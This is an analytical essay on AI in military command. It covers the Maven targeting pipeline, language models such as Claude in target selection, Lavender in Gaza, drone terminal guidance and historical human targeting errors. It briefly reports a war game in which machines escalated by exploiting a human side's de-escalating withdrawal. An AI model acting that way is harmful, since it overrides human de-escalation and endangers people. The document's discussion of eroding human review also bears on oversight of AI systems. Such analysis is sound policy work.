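Networks might also take initiative away from junior commanders. Simonetti and Tripodi argue in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020) that if a squad leader and a theatre commander see the same picture, the theatre commander will be tempted to direct the squad. They compare the German 7th Panzer Division, whose superiors could not control it in detail in 1940, with the US 1st Marine Division, whose entire chain of command watched its advance from afar in 2003. They add that in Afghanistan the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations that squads and platoons carried out.

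Simonetti and Tripodi expect AI to strengthen this tendency. They think machines will speed up observation, orientation and action, while decisions move up the hierarchy. Political leaders with a seemingly all-knowing program may then bypass the experienced staff who would have warned them of the risks. Johnson has a similar worry about "tactical generals", but Simonetti and Tripodi extend it to the decision to go to war, which could look temptingly easy.

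Simonetti and Tripodi's examples show that micromanagement has become possible, but they are weaker evidence that it is inevitable. The Marine commander in 2003 kept his autonomy because his superiors chose to let him, as Simonetti and Tripodi acknowledge. McChrystal had access to far more information than any general in 1940 and responded by delegating more. The high-level approvals in Afghanistan may have had more to do with the political consequences of killing civilians than with the network. Still, subordinates' autonomy now depends more on a general's restraint than it did in 1940, when generals often could not interfere.

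On the technology-centred view, that general has little reason for restraint. If command is information processing, a decision should go to whoever has the best information and the most capacity to process it. Sometimes that will be the unit at the front, but with a good network it may often be headquarters, or a computer at headquarters.

### When speed forces automation

In 2007 the US Marine general James Cartwright predicted that the decision cycle of the future would last "microseconds", not minutes. Some argue that if one side decides that fast, the other must automate or lose. This argument is powerful because it can apply even if machines have worse judgement than people, since a mediocre decision made before a missile lands may be better than a good one made afterwards.

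The argument is stronger when deciding takes up more of the cycle. Suppose deciding takes up a fraction *f* of the time between detecting something and acting on it. Eliminating it leaves 1 − *f* of the original time, so the cycle can become at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If a ship's crew take 20 seconds to respond to a missile and spend 15 of them deciding, *f* is 0.75 and automation could make the response up to four times as fast. If an air force takes an hour to hit a convoy and officers spend three minutes of it deciding, *f* is 0.05 and automation could make the response only about 5 per cent faster.

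| Decision | What usually takes the time | Gain from faster processing |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at an incoming missile | Recognising the threat and deciding | Large |
| Striking a convoy | Finding it and flying to it | Moderate, mostly in finding it |
| Sending an army overseas | Ships, aircraft, ports and permissions | Small |
| Responding to an attack of unclear origin | Establishing who did it and consulting allies | Small, and haste may be harmful |

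Missile defence is the strongest case for automation. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a crew who detect it 200 kilometres away have about two minutes to respond. Hughes argues that human approval may become a foregone conclusion against such weapons or large swarms.

Elsewhere, physical movement sets the pace. By Van Riper's count, Blue needed 23 days in Millennium Challenge to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, although its central concept was "rapid decisive operations". Better software might have improved the loading plans but would not have made the ships much faster.

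Thinking can also cause delays when no single decision is urgent. If an officer needs two minutes to review each of 1,000 possible targets, the list takes more than 33 hours. Targeting systems such as the Pentagon's Maven are attractive largely because they reduce this backlog. But once the force runs short of aircraft or munitions, a longer list of targets does not produce more strikes.

The threat from a faster enemy also depends on what the enemy does faster. If an enemy picks a target in one second but its missile flies for ten minutes, the defender still has up to ten minutes to respond. Faster targeting is a greater threat to a force that survives by moving before the enemy can aim. That force could automate its own decisions, but it could also hide, spread out or build better shelters, so automation is not its only possible response to the enemy's speed.

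Slower decisions can be useful in a political crisis. Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software detects signs of a missile deployment and recommends responses to leaders within minutes, before anyone is sure what the signs mean. If each side fears that waiting will leave it exposed, both have a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war. Hughes describes a RAND war game in which machines made the situation worse. When a human player withdrew forces to calm the situation, the machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. Watson thinks faster decisions bring real military advantage, but concludes that forces must also be able to regulate that speed.

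Annett suggests moving authority between people and machines as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. This is sensible, but somebody has to settle the conditions for the switch beforehand, because an officer with two minutes to stop a missile has no time to reconsider whether a person or a machine should be in charge.

### Control at the design stage

In *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro bases a general case for automation on decisions made in advance. He argues that people control a weapon mainly when they design the system, and that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. His argument relies on consistency as much as speed.

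In Santoro's main example, soldiers see a white van approaching after intelligence has linked a threat to such a van. They consider how it is moving, what time it is and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. Defenders of human control say that nobody can codify this judgement. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor safeguard.

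Any method of deciding will miss some dangerous vans and flag some harmless ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 vans carry explosives. A system that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous vans and 5 per cent of the harmless ones will catch 9 bombs and flag about 50 innocent drivers. A stricter setting might flag 70 per cent and 1 per cent respectively, catching 7 bombs and flagging about 10 innocent drivers. Choosing between these settings means deciding how many more missed bombs to accept in order to endanger fewer civilians. Santoro thinks this choice belongs in doctrine and rules of engagement, where those responsible can consider it properly, and not with individual soldiers, who will each make it differently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision.

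This proposal shares a good deal with the human-centred view, because people still decide what the outcomes are worth. But they decide in advance, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that to work for few military tasks. Armies already do something similar when they write rules of engagement. The disagreement is about whether a judgement made in advance will still be right when somebody acts on it.

The share of vans carrying explosives can differ between districts. Suppose that in the next district it is only one in 1,000. The looser setting still flags about 50 innocent drivers but catches at most one bomb. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged vans are dangerous, compared with about 15 per cent in the first district. A soldier who knows that the second district is quiet and that today is market day has information the designers lacked. Engineers could design the system to accept updated estimates,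 but people in the field would probably have to supply many of them.

Santoro anticipates the objection that war is too novel for a model trained on past data, and asks why a frightened person should cope any better. That is a good reply if the person has only the system's data and a few seconds, and Santoro limits the claim about human overrides to operators with "no more information than the system itself possesses". But many officers can get more information by telephoning another unit, sending a patrol or waiting. An enemy can also create novel situations on purpose, and a consistent rule is easier to study than many people who decide differently. Once the North Vietnamese knew what set off one sensor, they could try the same trick on every sensor of that type.

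Monitoring the system as a whole also has limits. Operators might notice if it suddenly began flagging twice as many vans, but to recognise that it had been wrong from the start, they would need to know who was in the vans. Armed forces often struggle to find out what they have hit. The dispute over how many trucks Igloo White had destroyed was still going on three decades later.

Santoro's answer on accountability is more convincing. Military justice already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to those who design, buy, test and deploy these systems. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed sound procedures. Even if everyone acts properly, the system could still kill a van full of civilians with nobody to punish, as can happen when a soldier makes an honest mistake.

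The essay lacks evidence that encoded rules make fewer or less serious errors than soldiers do. Consistency is a benefit only if the rule is good, because a consistent system with a badly chosen setting will make the same mistake wherever it is used.

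## How an AI targeting system shifts decisions, stage by stage

Santoro's proposal assumes that the people who set up a targeting system know which choices they are making for its later users. Setting up the Maven Smart System, the US armed forces' main AI targeting software, involves many such choices, and some are easy to overlook. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts cope with drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. More than 100,000 people now use the software, twice as many as in January 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

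CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of how Maven works, drawing on demonstrations, interviews and Palantir documents. The Pentagon has not published what an approving officer sees on the screen, so any description of that involves some inference.

Targets enter the system in two ways. Fixed sites usually come from lists that the United States has compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher parks beside a warehouse. The launcher has to pass through all nine stages below, but the warehouse skips detection if it is already on a list.

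| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents | One map with many layers |
| Object detection | Images and video | Labelled boxes around possible targets |
| Fusion with records | Detections, target databases, no-strike lists | A file on each possible target |
| Nomination | A detection or listed site that a user selects | An entry in the targeting queue |
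| Ranking | The queue and the commander's priorities | An order for dealing with the entries |
| Pairing with a weapon | The target and the forces within reach | Ranked options for attacking it |
| Approval | The target file, the chosen option, legal advice | An order, a refusal or a question |
| Strike | The order | An attack by a particular unit |
| Assessment | Images and reports from after the attack | An estimate of the damage |

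### From sensors to a box on the screen

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

At this stage, the software determines which sources count. An officer can open the map's layers and compare them, but the map doesn't show when a source is missing because nobody has connected it. At least two American intelligence databases have never been linked to the main target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main database dates from the 1980s, and staff still update much of it by hand.

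Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around the launcher. Someone has to set the confidence score at which a model draws a box, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as in the case of Santoro's vans. The officer can look at the image inside a box and reject a false alarm, but has little reason to search the parts of the image without boxes. The officer is therefore much better at catching false alarms than misses.

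Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figure. Even at the 2024 accuracy rates, Maven may find more launchers than analysts do, because it can check every image and they have time to open only a few. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

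### From a box to a target

In the fusion stage, the software combines a detection, such as a box around a lorry, with intelligence records that may help show whose lorry it is. These could be intercepted signals from the area or a database entry that assigns a warehouse there to a missile brigade. Combining them requires deciding whether two reports concern the same object and which to believe if they conflict. The age of a record also matters. An outdated entry led to the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026.

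Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which retells a Bloomberg report. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases.

The officer can see the resulting file, but a thick file may be weaker than it looks. Jon Lindsay, Goldfarb's co-author and a navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, uses the term "circular reporting" for documents that seem to confirm one another but repeat the same original error. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* applies Lindsay's findings to Maven. Software that gathers every document about a site could make circular reporting worse, or expose it by showing where each document came from.

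Nominating a target takes three clicks. In a March 2026 demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, moved a detection into the targeting queue with "left click, right click, left click". The queue looks like project-management software, with a column for each stage and targets moving from left to right. A person still makes a real choice, because a detection that nobody nominates goes no further. But adding a target is now very easy, while removing one still requires somebody to find a reason. Lindsay had seen a similar imbalance before Maven, when staffs had more machinery for building up targets than for checking the quality of that work.

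When there are more entries than people can study, their order affects which ones get reviewed. The Pentagon has not published how Maven ranks them. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 entries and the staff have time for 400. Nobody looks at the other 600 that day, although nobody has rejected them. An officer can sort the list differently, but first has to suspect that something important is near the bottom.

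### From a target to a strike

For the launcher, Maven proposes aircraft, missiles or guns and ranks them. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, users compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The quickest option may carry a bomb large enough to destroy the flats behind the warehouse. CSIS notes that Maven can show information about civilians in the same display, but the officer may still have to weigh it unaided. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so don't get them.

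The approving officer receives a target, a recommended way to attack it and a lawyer's advice. The officer can open the images, question the analysts or refuse. It is harder for the officer to see the setting that determined which boxes appeared, the options dropped from the list and the databases not connected to the system. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). The policy preserves the officer's authority, but the officer's influence depends on being able to find out what is not in the file.

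Albergotti reports that reviewers look again at planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also ask for a separate check of the underlying intelligence. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, rejects the idea that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. But in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he warns that reviewers may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

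The software has the least influence on the strike itself. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes Maven's first army test, in 2020, in which soldiers confirmed that the system had found a decommissioned tank and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Officers can watch the target on a live feed, but whether they can still stop the attack depends mostly on the weapon, because a pilot can turn back but a rocket in flight usually cannot.

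After a strike, Maven displays new images of the site and stores the damage reports. An image can show that the warehouse has lost its roof but may not show who was inside. According to KEYT, analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence more fully after a noteworthy strike. Lewis thinks whether a person or a machine made the decision matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, a force cannot tell whether faster targeting has also become more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, although that alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

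### What language models added

Palantir added large language models to its military software in late 2024, and the Iran war in 2026 was their first large-scale use in combat. The model was Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask questions in ordinary English instead of searching each database. The models summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimated that the language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS does not explain how the official arrived at either number.

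Accounts of Claude's part in choosing targets conflict. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other models and does not itself recommend targets. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN reporter Lyngaas cites several people familiar with the operations who say tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Baker thinks the attention to Claude is a distraction, because older systems find the objects, combine the sensor data and match weapons to targets.

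Even a summary can shape a decision, as the filter room's work did in 1940. A model that reduces forty documents about the warehouse to one paragraph may leave out a report that families have moved in. An officer can check the summary against the documents, but always doing so would use up much of the time the summary saved.

A supplier can also try to set its own limits, as Anthropic did in its contract dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to remove terms that barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

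### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date the achievement to 2022.

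The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell covered a large area and faced an enemy trying to survive. The figure of 20 also excludes many people the cell relied on, including engineers from at least 21 companies. Probasco, who set out to explain how the Corps built Maven, does not report how often either cell chose the wrong target. Targeting in 2003 was not always accurate. Baker notes that Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting that year, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed the intended person.

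A large saving in labour is still plausible. If analysts really spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data, software that did all of this would let each one do about 33 times as much. Decision-making seems to speed up much less. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* cites a senior targeting officer's estimate of 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from work that required little judgement, which is a good argument for automating it.

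Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Baker calculates that each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things.

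The first day's pace was also exceptional. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration, reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The pace therefore fell by about two-thirds after the first day. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cooper's predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, says Central Command had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets a day. If so, something other than the system's capacity set the pace for most of the campaign. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces.

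The number of reviewers on the first day is not public. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift without a break, they would have had 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If each target needed three separate checks, such as the images, the records and the legal position, they would have had 4.8 minutes for each check.

This estimate probably understates the time available for fixed sites, since analysts may have studied them for years. If the same 20 people spread the final review over two days, they would have twice as long, or 28.8 minutes per target. But the earlier analysis helps only if it is still correct, and a reviewer with a few minutes may confirm that a file is complete yet miss that the building has changed hands.

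Reviewers could also divide their time unequally. If they spend five minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. This seems a much better use of their time, if someone can tell which 100 need it. Maven's new warnings about inconsistent intelligence could help identify them, but would also give the software more influence, because a target without a warning would get only five minutes of review.

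Extra time can be valuable if people use it to question a target. Baker describes Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the coalition's air operations centre in 2003. British officers there reconsidered risks more methodically than their American counterparts, and the shifts they led had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. The British officers also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so the extra deliberation may not explain the whole difference.

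### Lavender and the choice of threshold

Lavender, an AI system that Israeli forces used in Gaza, identifies suspected members of Hamas. Membership of an armed group is harder to confirm from a picture than the presence of a launcher, so the person reviewing a target depends more on the system's records.

Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) summarises reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that, early in the war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports that some decisions took as little as 20 seconds and that reviewers confirmed only that the target was male. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. If 100 of those names were wrong, the check would catch only the women among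 them.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later reporting and think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. On this account, the most important decision was what confidence level to accept, and commanders made it before any name reached a reviewer.

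The two accounts disagree about how long reviews took, but both could be partly right. A commander can set a low threshold and also leave reviewers little time. Even a careful reviewer may have to approve a doubtful name if the rules allow that much doubt. Records of the thresholds and of how often reviewers rejected names would help show which mattered more. If the threshold mattered more, people exercised a good deal of control over Lavender, and the main responsibility for its results lies with those who set the threshold.

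### Ukraine's software and drones

Kahn and colleagues note that Ukraine's battle-management programs, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, combine battlefield data and recommend actions. These programs do some of the same work as Maven, but a Ukrainian crew flying its own drone can often watch a target directly and notice that it has moved or that civilians have arrived. A reviewer in a distant headquarters with five minutes to read a file may know less about the target, despite having access to far more data.

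Many attack drones depend on a radio link, which often fails as they approach the target. Some now carry software that can guide the final part of the flight. The pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video, and an onboard computer compares each new frame with the selected image and steers towards the match. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues without the pilot.

A drone of this kind would still count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack in the last seconds if a child runs into the road. Artillery crews have never been able to do so once a shell is in the air. However, the software adds the risk of losing the vehicle behind smoke and locking on to something similar nearby.

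A drone that searched for its own targets would take over a much larger decision, but camouflage makes automated searching difficult. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are hidden.

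## Human error and bias in the military record

If a targeting program finds fewer than half of its targets, whether that is good enough depends partly on how well people do the same job. People arguing about AI in command often use famous military mistakes for that comparison. Official inquiries into four of these mistakes show what people knew and when, though the inquiries have weaknesses. The errors in these four cases were mainly human, but automated systems also played a part in other cases, such as when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

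### The assumption behind Israel's surprise in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took its army by surprise. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli government appointed to investigate, blamed the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Military intelligence called this "the conception". By October 1973 it was out of date, but analysts still used it to explain away what they saw. They knew that both neighbours had massed troops on an unprecedented scale, but took the Syrian deployment for a defensive one and the Egyptian deployment for an exercise. The day before the war they became less confident, yet they still rated an attack as "low probability", or even lower.

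The commission's criticism of the director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, describes overconfidence. Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way, and the commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. He also failed to use extra means of gathering intelligence that might have shown he was wrong. The promise probably did as much harm as the forecast, because the army relied on it and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone. At about 4.30 on Saturday morning, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, so the army had nine and a half hours to prepare instead of thirteen and a half.

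Zeira had some reason for confidence. That spring he had advised that war was unlikely when other leaders feared an attack, and no attack came. But wars are rare, so one correct forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Kahneman and Klein would distrust an expert's intuition in this kind of environment.

Many writers attribute the failure of the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961 to groupthink, the tendency of members of a close group to keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972 and used the landing as one of his main examples. President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the decisive meetings.

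Groupthink explains Israel's surprise in 1973 less well. The commission found that the army's Intelligence Branch alone evaluated intelligence for the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister. Leaders who hear only one assessment may accept it without any pressure to conform. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* rightly objects that governments always have to work from assumptions, some of which turn out to be wrong, but the commission's complaint was that analysts had stopped testing the assumption known as the conception. The head of research, Arye Shalev, testified that he had kept an open mind about it, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it.

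More information might not have helped much. According to *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (2011), Israel had "ample and accurate information" about enemy movements but misread the intention behind them.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone with support from an AWACS, a radar aircraft that warns and directs other aircraft. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the military investigations in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which shows that many people could have prevented the attack.

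The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had entered the zone, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots had reason to expect no friendly aircraft there, because fighters were supposed to search the area before anyone else entered. They twice reported unknown radar contacts, but the AWACS crew did not mention the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the exchange. Each fighter pilot then made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. The wingman could not identify them but did not say so when the lead pilot asked for confirmation.

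The Air Force's accident board described a "chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force and a failure to integrate the Army's helicopters with Air Force operations. Some of this was easy to fix, and within 24 hours commanders had begun adding helicopter flight times to the daily schedule for aircrews.

GAO thought the board had left out important facts about the pilots. The pilots were required to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, the air commander's representative on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that representative's order to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had reminded pilots of the rule. Officials also described a fierce rivalry with F-16 pilots, which one official thought might explain a rush to shoot. The helicopters posed no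 threat, so the pilots had time to check.

GAO also rejected the board president's conclusion that the fighters received no reply because the helicopters were using the wrong electronic identification code. A later analysis indicated that some of the fighters' interrogations should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters used. The Air Force never established why they did not.

Military authorities investigated 14 officers and court-martialled only one, the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. The Air Force chief of staff later disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years. The blame is hard to divide because the pilots fired the missiles, but a brief warning from the AWACS crew might have stopped them.

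### The hospital in Kunduz

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The crew believed they were firing on a government compound that Afghan forces planned to clear of Taliban fighters. United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) lists 30 dead and 37 wounded, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) reports 42 dead.

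The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and the charity had sent its location to several headquarters as the fighting worsened. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, before the crew could get their usual briefing, and one of its communications systems failed on the way. The crew then moved to avoid a threat from the ground and could not locate targets as precisely from their new position.

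When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a compound nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. The navigator asked whether it was the target. The controller on the ground could not see it, so he asked his commander, who asked the Afghans. The controller said yes 15 seconds later. When the crew reported nine men walking around, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and the men were therefore hostile.

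The crew then had a good chance to discover the mistake. The gunship moved directly overhead, which made its sensors more accurate, and when a crew member entered the coordinates again, they pointed to a different compound, which was the correct target. The crew asked for a description of the target and heard that it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly matched, so they targeted it again. They had correct coordinates and a working sensor but relied on a description from people who could not see the building, although one crew member complained that the controller was "being very vague".

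Time pressure does not explain the mistake well. The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing, and nobody compared its location with the no-strike list. The crew saw no hostile act, and the ground commander had no authority to order an offensive strike. Hospital staff and the United Nations began alerting American commands 11 minutes into the attack, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to realise what was happening.

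Fatigue is a more plausible cause, at least for the people on the ground, who had fought for almost four days with little rest. US Central Command (CENTCOM) mentions it in its summary of the findings. Tired people are more likely to accept the first answer that seems to fit and less likely to recheck it. Fatigue explains the ground commander's errors better than those of the gunship crew, who had flown in that evening.

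In his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015), the American commander in Afghanistan, called the attack an accident "caused primarily by human error". His investigators had reported "leadership failures at many levels" over the preceding days. Campbell accepted their answers to his specific questions but rejected some of their general findings as unrelated to the strike's proximate cause. How far back an official traces the causes therefore affects whether a few people or a whole organisation seem to be at fault. Campbell still adopted recommendations for the organisation, including a written procedure for using the no-strike list.

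### The drone strike in Kabul

During the evacuation of Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members, and a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the cell mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car around the city for eight hours.

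The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this can mislead a team watching a car. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent chance that the driver is an attacker, then see him do five things, such as stopping at an office or loading containers. An attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of doing each, and an aid worker 75 per cent. If the five acts are independent, the chance that he is an attacker should rise only to about 22 per cent. If the team neglect the innocent explanations and treat each act as twice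 as likely from an attacker, they will reach 78 per cent, and longer surveillance would increase their confidence without improving their accuracy.

The cell also missed a child who was visible in the compound on video two minutes before the launch, CBS News reported. This may have been confirmation bias or a failure of attention. Said, who knew there was a child to look for, acknowledged that he had weeks to study data the cell had to assess in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

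Said, the Pentagon investigator, found no crime or criminal negligence in the Kabul drone strike. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. His full report is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much each fault contributed.

Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes, because the Kabul strike involved unusual time pressure and threat. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises doubts about the programme's basic methods, and The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind deadly strikes "often razor thin". The Kabul strike received exceptional scrutiny because journalists could reach the family. Settling the question would require reviewing many strikes, including those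 that nobody complained about.

### Measuring mistakes and misconduct

Famous cases show how people make mistakes but not how often. One of the few overall figures comes from the 1991 Gulf War. In *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), the congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported that American forces accidentally killed 35 of the 146 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. Investigators had unusually good physical evidence because American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave distinctive traces on the vehicles they hit, and Iraq had no such shells.

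Friendly fire's share of American deaths depends as much on how many Americans the enemy killed as on American mistakes. Iraqi forces killed 111 Americans. If they had killed 1,000 and friendly fire had still killed 35, its share would have been about 3 per cent. The Office also thought that the usual estimates of friendly fire in earlier wars were too low, because nobody had investigated as carefully. The 1991 figure therefore does not show that soldiers had become more careless. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many times soldiers decided whether to shoot, which nobody recorded.

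A US Army mental health team measured deliberate misconduct in Iraq by surveying 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006. According to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), about 10 per cent admitted unnecessarily damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking a non-combatant. Those with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. The Sun Journal reported that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines thought non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

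*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives higher figures for the soldiers in the same survey, reporting that 13 per cent had damaged property and 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone. The Army may have adjusted its published figures for differences in rank, sex and time in Iraq, as it did for the following year's survey. Only 44 per cent of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

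All these numbers come from anonymous questionnaires. Some soldiers may have hidden what they did, and several may have reported the same misconduct by their unit. The team also chose units that had seen the most combat, so the results do not represent all American troops in Iraq. Mental Health Advisory Team V (2008), which used almost the same sampling strategy a year later, recommended surveying whole platoons to avoid bias.

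Training may also reduce misconduct. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in one division used film clips to lead 60- to 90-minute discussions of battlefield ethics. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and after the training. The share reporting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report mistreatment of a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so the training may not explain all of the change. Intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers allowed for combat experience.

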